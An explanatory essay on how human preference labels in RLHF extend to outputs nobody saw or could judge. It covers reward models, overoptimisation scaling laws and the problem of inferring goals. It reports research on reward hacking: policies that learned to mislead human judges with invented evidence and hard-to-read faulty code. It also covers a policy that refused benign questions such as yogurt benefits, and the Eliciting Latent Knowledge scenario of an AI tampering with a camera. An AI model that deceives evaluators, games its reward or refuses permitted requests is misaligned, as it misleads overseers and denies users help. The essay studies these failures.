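# What human preference labels mean for AI outputs that people never saw or could not judge

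## How a few people's comparisons become a score for every answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare answers and record which one is better. A second AI model learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and the system then learns to produce answers that score well. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) traces the now standard form of the method to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022.

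Developers turned to comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A short program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can usually say which of two letters is more tactful, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a developer can spend millions of dollars on comparisons and still collect very few relative to the number of answers the finished system will write. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, who can ask for anything. Almost every answer they get is one that nobody compared with an alternative beforehand.

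### From a choice to a number

Developers start with a pretrained model, a language model that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They usually train it further on example answers, then sample several answers from it to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Answer A is short and firm, while answer B is longer and apologetic. An annotator, a person employed or recruited to compare answers, reads both and picks A, and this choice is recorded as a preference label.

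Real annotation has more steps. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked OpenAI documents, that contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Some developers ask annotators to compare answers on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", while others use eight points, which rules out a tie. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Every pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

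Most of this detail disappears before training. Developers usually keep only the direction of the preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" both become "A beat B". Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, when the gains had shrunk. The remaining label shows only that A was judged better than the alternative on the screen, so both letters could still misstate the law. It also omits the annotator's reasons. The annotator may have weighed correctness against politeness and clarity, but, as Oprea and Bâra stress, the model receives the whole judgement as a single comparison.

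From many such records the developer builds a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the common construction: take a pretrained language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

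P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the firm letter scores 1.5 and the apologetic one 0.5, the gap is 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers the firm letter is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula.

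Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For each labelled pair, the training algorithm computes the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is about 0.31 when A's score is higher by 1 and about 1.31 when B's score is higher by 1. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to reduce the penalty, and the pairs with the most effect are those that the scores rank opposite to the annotator's choice. Developers commonly go through the data only once, because repeated passes tend to make the model memorise particular pairs.

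The resulting scores match human preferences only loosely, even on familiar material. Oprea and Bâra evaluated ten language models on a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating preferred from rejected answers scores 1. Adding four features (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. Training probably cannot remove all of the remaining error, because annotators disagree about what makes an answer better.

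The last stage trains the policy, the AI model that will answer users. It normally starts from the same kind of pretrained model. The policy produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts without an annotator reading the answers. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective because it takes the annotators' place during the part of training that changes the policy's behaviour most directly. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labels. The policy's own probabilities then serve as the score, so these methods also extend a limited set of comparisons to everything the policy might write.

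### A score with no edge

The reward model is a function that assigns a real number to every possible pair of prompt and answer. It scores another letter to a landlord, and also a sixty-page brief on tenancy law, a proof in algebraic geometry or a page of random characters. The score alone doesn't show how many similar comparisons it is based on, which may be hundreds for the letter and none for the brief.

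Under this formula, different reward models can fit the same labels equally well. Suppose that in a set of labeled pairs, the preferred answer is always both more accurate and longer. A reward model that tracks accuracy fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that tracks length. The two models would rank a pair differently only if the longer answer were less accurate, and the set contains no such pair. Something other than the labels must therefore determine which model the developer gets. Oprea and Bâra list favoring longer or more polite answers among the superficial patterns that reward models may pick up.

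The labels also provide very little information about how answers to different prompts compare. Annotators choose between answers to the same prompt, so the model would fit every label just as well if we added 10 to every score for the boiler prompt and left the other scores unchanged. A high score on an unfamiliar prompt is therefore weak evidence by itself that the answer is good.

A probability of 95% predicts that annotators would very probably choose A, but it doesn't show how well founded that prediction is. Likewise, a gap near zero between two scores could come from a thousand labels that split evenly, or the model could have no relevant data and the scores could be close by chance. An ordinary reward model doesn't distinguish these cases. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their uncertainty, does so by requiring an upper and a lower bound around each score.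 *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on three sets of preference data. Most of them helped to identify the cases that the reward model scored accurately, but how much they helped varied between datasets.

This problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is applied to. Some of the shift occurs because users bring new subjects and new kinds of task, but training also causes it. The annotators compared answers from an early version of the policy, and the next stage of training changes the policy so that its answers score more highly. Successful training therefore moves the policy away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on.

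Developers know this, and their main remedy is to collect more labels. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that comparisons should use outputs from the current model or a closely related one, because each model writes differently. Data collection for Llama 2 had 14 stages. New labels reflect the policy's current behaviour more closely, which may well be enough for boiler letters. They help less with the tenancy brief, because more annotation is useful only if the annotators can tell a good brief from a bad one. Reviewing earlier studies, Oprea and Bâra conclude that a reward model's high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-behaved policy, and that combining several reward models makes the scores more robust but does not remove every blind spot a policy could exploit.

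### Where human judgement enters training in 2026

Preference labels no longer supply all of the reward, and for some abilities they supply almost none of it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts current practice into three kinds: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards are used mostly for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, for example against a known solution. Rubrics break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion, and the results combine into one number. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between automatic checks, which are reliable but need a checkable outcome, and reward models built on preferences, which apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. Even with a perfect checker, the developer must still decide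 how much correctness should count against, say, length or style.

Rubrics are often built from human preference labels. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), an AI model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that people have already compared. A check then revises or discards any rubric that fails to reproduce the original human choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for judging long research reports, with human comparisons as the main training signal. The best of these rubrics, which are then used in place of human judgments, agreed with people's choice between two reports only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

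The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved further from human labels. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), an engineer's summary of how the company built its V4 model, the model being trained also acts as the judge on tasks that are hard to verify. It replaces a separate reward model and needs minimal human annotation. This design makes human judgement more remote, and makes it harder to tell which part of a verdict came from people.

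Large developers elsewhere still pay for comparisons. Anthropic's system card for the 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and describes the aim of this phase of training as behaviour in line with the values in Claude's published constitution. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for having AI do the work, and one person who had trained models for various companies admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Lambert writes that people outside the companies do not know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI.

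So human comparisons matter most, directly or indirectly, for qualities that no program can check, such as the soundness of advice, the clarity of an explanation, tone, the handling of a delicate request, or the quality of a long report. These are also the areas where it is hardest to find out later whether a score was right.

What the score expresses is debatable even for answers similar to the labelled ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded choices did not reflect a real preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, or exercising their own authority. It places InstructGPT under the first, partly because OpenAI selected annotators for their agreement with its researchers. On that reading, the score expresses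 the developer's preferences.

The difficulty is greater for answers unlike those people labelled. Suppose the tenancy brief receives a high score, though no annotator read it and few could have assessed it. The score might still reflect what the annotators would choose, or what they would choose if they knew more law. It might instead reflect associations the pretrained model learned from its training text, or the wishes of the company that set the task. It is therefore unclear whose preference the score represents, if anyone's.

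## Three ways an answer can lie beyond the labels

A developer who doubts the score of a boiler letter can check it by showing the letter to an annotator. With the tenancy brief, this works only if the annotator knows the law. On some questions, even complete knowledge wouldn't help, because people have no settled preference for a label to record.

These cases call for different remedies, so they are worth naming separately. An unseen output is one that no annotator labelled, though annotators could have judged it. An unjudgeable output is one that annotators can't assess reliably even when they see it. A preference is unformed when the annotator has no settled preference to report.

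### A poem, a program and a life of 300 years

Suppose a user asks for a poem for a colleague's retirement. Nobody has read the poem that the policy writes, but an annotator could read it and a rival in two minutes and say which is better. Annotators will disagree about poems, but each can still give an answer, and the developer can ask as many annotators as the budget allows. The score predicts those answers, so the developer can check it by collecting them.

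Suppose the user asks for a payroll program several thousand lines long. The program works, except that it miscalculates overtime in weeks when the clocks change. An annotator tries it on a few employees, gets correct figures and prefers it to a clumsier program without the fault. The label is mistaken by the annotator's own standard, because the annotator wants people to be paid correctly. A reward model could predict the label perfectly and still be wrong about what the annotator wants. Whether an answer is unjudgeable depends on who is judging it, how much time they have and what tools they can use. A payroll engineer with a free week might find the fault, and so might an annotator with a good AI assistant.

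The last case could arise if medicine allowed people to live for 300 years and a government asked an AI system whether anyone should be able to hold the same job for two centuries. The annotator understands both of the recommendations being compared, and neither has a hidden fault. But the annotator has never lived such a life or met anyone who has, and may have no view about how to weigh a very long career against the prospects of the young. The annotator will pick one anyway, because the form requires a choice. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that people form while answering a question, and it can depend on how the question is worded.

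All three cases leave the same record, "A beat B", so a developer can't tell from the labels alone which case applies. It helps to ask again with different wording, or to ask people who have more time and expertise. Judgements of the payroll program should converge with more time and expertise. Judgements about the 300-year career may instead shift with the wording, in no consistent direction, while a preference between two poems should mostly survive both changes. One output can also raise all three problems. For example, the payroll program might have a help page that nobody has read, a hidden fault in its arithmetic, and a rule for dividing bonuses in a kind of firm that doesn't exist yet.

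### Proofs that nobody needs to judge

Mathematics in 2026 is a hard test for this scheme. AI systems now solve major open problems, and when they write a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, even if the proof is far too long for any annotator to judge. If mathematicians wanted only correctness, mathematics would have no unjudgeable outputs left.

Many mathematicians want understanding more than solutions. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In the declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual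 understanding". They explain that when a person solved a famous problem, it was a reliable sign of new ideas, because people generally couldn't solve it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that trains AI to solve problems as a benchmark can get the solution without the rest of this process.

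A label on such a proof would have to record whether the proof brings understanding. This is partly a question about an unseen output, since experts could read the proof and say whether they learned anything. It is also partly impossible to judge at the time of labelling, because the signatories describe a process that takes years.

There may be an unformed preference here as well. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the mathematics site Proofs and Prompts, that what counts as understanding changes over time. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades, fills thousands of pages, and is more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The signatories, who numbered more than 7,000 by the time Nguyen's reply appeared, plainly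 have a settled view, and disagreement between settled views doesn't make a preference unformed. But if Nguyen is right, a label that mathematicians give in 2026 records a standard that their own use of AI is about to change.

### Selecting for the score

Solving problems was a good sign of understanding until companies began to train for it directly. A reward model's score can likewise stop being a good sign of answer quality once an AI is trained to raise it, even if the reward model isn't very bad.

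Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in every 1,000 sensibly and wildly overrates the remaining one. A developer who samples a single answer has a 0.1% chance of getting an overrated one. But developers often use best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer then keeps an overrated answer whenever the sample contains one. If the samples are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 samples, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

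An ordinary accuracy test, which counts how often the reward model ranks pairs of answers as people did, would barely detect the fault. Only about one random pair in 500 contains an overrated answer, so a model that ranks all the remaining pairs correctly is at least 99.8% accurate. Yet when the same model chooses among 1,000 answers, it picks a bad one most of the time.

This helps to explain Oprea and Bâra's conclusion that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee a well-behaved policy. Accuracy is an average over sampled answers, while optimisation selects for the highest scores, including mistaken ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs the "reward-model generalization gap". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward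 optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that, for a simple class of reward models, a policy trained on the plain estimated scores can fail even though those scores converge on the true ones as labels accumulate. In the same setting, a policy trained on deliberately pessimistic estimates succeeds, provided that the labels cover the relevant answers well enough.

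Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They also warned that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a real example of an overrated answer. It trained policies with a harmlessness score based on the public Anthropic comparisons. When the training gave heavy weight to harmlessness, the policies refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate reward model, kept out of training, gave them low scores. On a different dataset, whose prompts really were harmful, refusing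 was the right response and the problem didn't arise. The yogurt refusal is a clear example of an output that annotators never saw but would have rejected at once.

### Measuring the turn

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the quality that the score should track stalls or falls. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept 10% of the pairs as a test set. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

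They measured how far a policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With d for the square root of this divergence and R for the average gain in gold score, the results fitted two curves:

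Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the number of labels. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable as the policy moves away. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. A developer who goes twice the best distance therefore loses the entire gain, even though the proxy score may still be rising. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 and then tested it on up to 60,000, so the formula predicted results it had not been fitted to.

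Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimisation also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

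Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 on a larger scale, to find out how far a given number of labels allows a policy to move. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and they then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They also derived an upper limit on the gain, for a simplified model in which the true values of answers follow a bell curve:

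gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true values, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the labels. Once K is large enough for the policy to use all of it, moving further adds risk with no prospect of a higher gain.

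The formula implies that each additional label helps less. In the experiments, the peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, this fitted far better than growth in proportion to M (R² of 0.992 against 0.571). The pattern roughly held even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. The distance a policy can safely move therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so collecting ten times as many lets a developer move the policy only slightly further.

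In both studies the gold model could score any output, and its score would always have been decisive, so these curves measure only what happens with unseen outputs. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work, because a real label may differ from what the person wanted, for instance when an annotator chose an answer that only appeared to meet the request.

### Fresh labels and a shorter journey

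Developers have two good ways to respond to these problems. They can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, so that people see outputs they hadn't seen before, and they can limit how far the policy moves between rounds.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model at each, the final gold score should rise by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same throughout. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small models and a gold model in place of annotators. With one round of labels, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best,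 and restarting the policy from its original state each time was the safest choice, because a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four under every design.

Developers usually limit movement with a penalty, maximising the score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the overrated answer, originally 1 in 1,000, scores 7 points above all the others. With λ = 1 its probability rises to about 52%, but with λ = 2 it reaches only about 3%. The penalty would hold back an answer that really was that much better just as strongly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It didn't improve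 the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

In image generators, a limit protects what the reward ignores, such as the rest of the picture when the reward only checks whether the lettering is correct. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training can push such generators towards visibly damaged pictures unlike anything the pretrained model would have produced. Their remedy ties training to the preferred examples, and on a toy benchmark it scored 0.899, against 0.629 for the standard method.

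The limit matters more as systems become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective provably tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, constraining the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

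So the replies are largely convincing for unseen outputs. A developer who relabels often and trains in short steps would soon catch the yogurt refusals. The replies are weaker for the payroll program, because training can make its fault harder for annotators to find.

### When the annotators approve the fault

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human judges. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for hard algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right.

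The researchers trained two policies to answer the questions. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could run the programs.

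| Training reward | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training and tried slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test that a student wrote. In one pair of faulty programs, the later version passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one 58.3%, but only the later one passed all the student's own tests. On the reading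 questions, the trained policies produced invented or cherry-picked evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. More readers accepted wrong answers with complete confidence, so asking annotators how sure they were wouldn't have flagged these cases.

The policies weren't instructed to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems or to annotators with better help. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. If people overlook a certain kind of fault, answers with that fault keep their high scores, and new labels from the same people confirm those scores.

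When annotators have not formed a preference, there is even less to correct their labels against. No extra test would show that an annotator was wrong about the 300-year career, and the annotator reads the question in words the policy wrote. If the choice depends on the wording, training on approval will favour whatever wording wins approval. Relabelling would then show annotators agreeing more and more with the policy, and their agreement could be entirely sincere.

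## What a label stands for

Wen and colleagues already knew the right answers, and without them could not have told that their trained models misled people. A developer with only preference labels can't check outputs against known answers, and has to decide what the labels are evidence of.

A preference label is commonly interpreted in one of four ways. It may record what the annotator chose, which helps predict their future choices. It may be evidence of what the annotator wants, which the developer can recover by correcting for mistakes. It may be evidence of a fact or quality the annotator is trying to detect, such as whether a program works, in which case the annotator's role is closer to measuring something than to expressing a want. Or it may stand in for the annotator's idealised preference, meaning what they would prefer with more information, more time or better reasoning.

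For two retirement poems these answers mostly coincide. They come apart when an output has a fault that annotators miss.

### One program and four scores

Suppose annotators compare the payroll program that miscalculates overtime when the clocks change with a clumsier program that doesn't. They pick the faulty program 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39, in its favour. After being told about the fault, they reject the faulty program 90% of the time, and the gap becomes ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20.

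| What the label stands for | Share picking the faulty program that the score should predict | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators choose | 80% | +1.39 |
| What they want, without the mistake | 10% | −2.20 |
| Whether the program calculates pay correctly | 0% | no finite value |
| What they would prefer after a month in a payroll office | 60% | +0.41 |

A program either calculates pay correctly or it doesn't. If the annotators' job was to detect whether it does, the 10% who still pick the faulty program are wrong or are answering some other question. The payroll office example shows how idealised preferences differ from corrected mistakes. Suppose a month there leads annotators to care most about payslips that employees can check for themselves, and only the faulty program prints those. Many would then pick it again, knowing about the fault, because their aims have changed. The 60%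 figure is invented, and it is debatable whether there is always one answer to what a person would prefer under better conditions.

Ordinary training favours a gap of +1.39. When labels split 80 to 20, a reward model with that gap has an average penalty of 0.50 per label, compared with 1.86 for a reward model with a gap of −2.20. If the developer cares about what annotators want, the second model is better, despite its higher training penalty.

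Careful wording can narrow down what a label means. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* says that "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" is compatible with all three of the roles it distinguishes. "Which best fits company policy?" directs annotators to the designers' judgement, while asking whether a statement is true, given what the annotator knows, directs them to a fact. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output calls for a decision from the annotators. Better wording clarifies what annotators are being asked, but it doesn't help them see the overtime fault. If asked which program calculates pay correctly, they might still pick the faulty one 80% of the time.

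The usual checks on annotators could miss the problem too. Many developers measure how often annotators agree with one another, but here four in five agree on a mistake. Others compare annotators' answers with those of their own staff, who may have overlooked the same fault.

### Why more labels don't settle the matter

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A label records a choice that someone made under particular conditions, including what they saw, what they knew, how long they had and what the form asked.
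2. To get from that choice to a want, a fact or an idealised preference, a developer needs an error model, an assumption about how people's choices depart from what they want or are trying to detect.
3. Different goals, combined with different error models, can produce exactly the same choices.
4. More labels collected in the same way only show more of those choices, so they fit every such combination equally well.
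5. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't reliably pick out the right one.
6. So labels alone can't tell a developer what they stand for. Something else has to.

The need for an error model is easy to overlook because the standard formula, Bradley–Terry, can already be read as one. In this reading, people choose partly at random and make more mistakes when two answers are close in value, but the worse answer never wins more than half the time. An answer that wins 80% of comparisons must therefore be the better one, however many labels the developer collects. That inference is reasonable when errors are scattered, but it fails if most people make the same error. For example, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to believe a statement when its wording is confident.

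How often people choose each option determines their underlying values only after someone has fixed the error model. One proof seems to contradict this, but it relies on such a model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the result, by Skalse and colleagues, that a developer who knows how often people would choose each option in every possible pair can work out the values, up to a constant. This works because the logistic function is invertible, so each probability corresponds to exactly one gap in value. The proof assumes that people choose in the way this formula describes and see everything relevant.

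Economists use the same formula but interpret it in almost the opposite way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economics and machine learning infer preferences from behaviour. In the economic models, people choose the best option every time, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see. On this interpretation, the 20% who picked the clumsier program had reasons the developer doesn't know about. The labels would be the same if, as the other interpretation holds, some of the annotators had made mistakes.

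Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" that removes every practical limit. A developer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A system that follows the table does exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the system must depart from the table somewhere, and identifying where requires a model of the person's errors. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

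Comparisons ease this limit a little because judging programs is easier than writing them. A policy trained on perfect predictions of annotators' choices may therefore write better programs than any annotator could, but it is still limited by their judgement. A perfect model of these annotators would still give the overtime fault +1.39.

A developer also can't train an error model in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. The table's predictions are already perfect, and accuracy doesn't show which parts of a person's behaviour to discard. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Progress in cognitive science might also show that the question wasn't well defined.

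Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains in which people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Later work on navigation supports this. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Writing a letter about a broken boiler is probably more like driving, while writing a sixty-page brief on tenancy law is more like designing a city.

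### A goal, its opposite and no goal at all

The claims about different goals and about simplicity rest on a theorem from 2018. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure, with all its biases, that turns those values into behaviour π. An observer sees only π and looks for a pair that produces it:

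p(R) = π

Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores R and always outputs π. This feels like a cheat, and most people would respond that scientists face the same problem with any data and solve it by preferring simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue roughly like this:

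1. Take the simplest pair that produces the behaviour. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to output π.
2. From π, a few more lines are enough to build pairs that nobody would accept. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a perfectly greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
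3. These absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, and simplicity can't exclude them.
4. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image. Replace R with −R, and replace p with a planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward it receives. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

In the payroll case, annotators who want correct pay but overlook clock changes would pick the faulty program 80% of the time. So would those who want exactly the programs they pick, those who want nothing and click out of habit, and those who want people to be paid wrongly but are systematically bad at achieving it.

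The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above take little code. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account has to include the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may give different answers at different times. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is among the simplest, but so are the absurd pairs and the mirror image.

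Choosing the wrong pair can lead to very bad results. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues about a system with no information about the true reward function. Whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

A milder ambiguity would remain even if people never made mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, however rich the data, an ideally rational agent's behaviour determines its reward only up to a "shaping" term that depends on the agent's situation. Lang and colleagues note that, under the usual technical assumptions, such a term doesn't change which policy is best. This makes the ambiguity mostly harmless, whereas replacing a goal with its opposite does change the best policy.

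### The vault and the camera

A reward model built from a capable pretrained model may contain information that the annotators lack. For example, it might represent the overtime fault internally. Its score could depend on that information or only on what annotators would notice.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this choice through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its AI predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and carries out the sequences whose predicted footage people rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI must represent the tampering internally, since otherwise it couldn't predict the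 footage.

The developer therefore trains an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training questions come from easy cases in which people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- The direct translator takes what the AI represents about the room and converts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer.

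The two reporters give identical answers in every case that people judge correctly, so training penalises them equally. They differ when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people can't detect. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. The developer can't add such cases to the training data because the people who write the answers would get them wrong.

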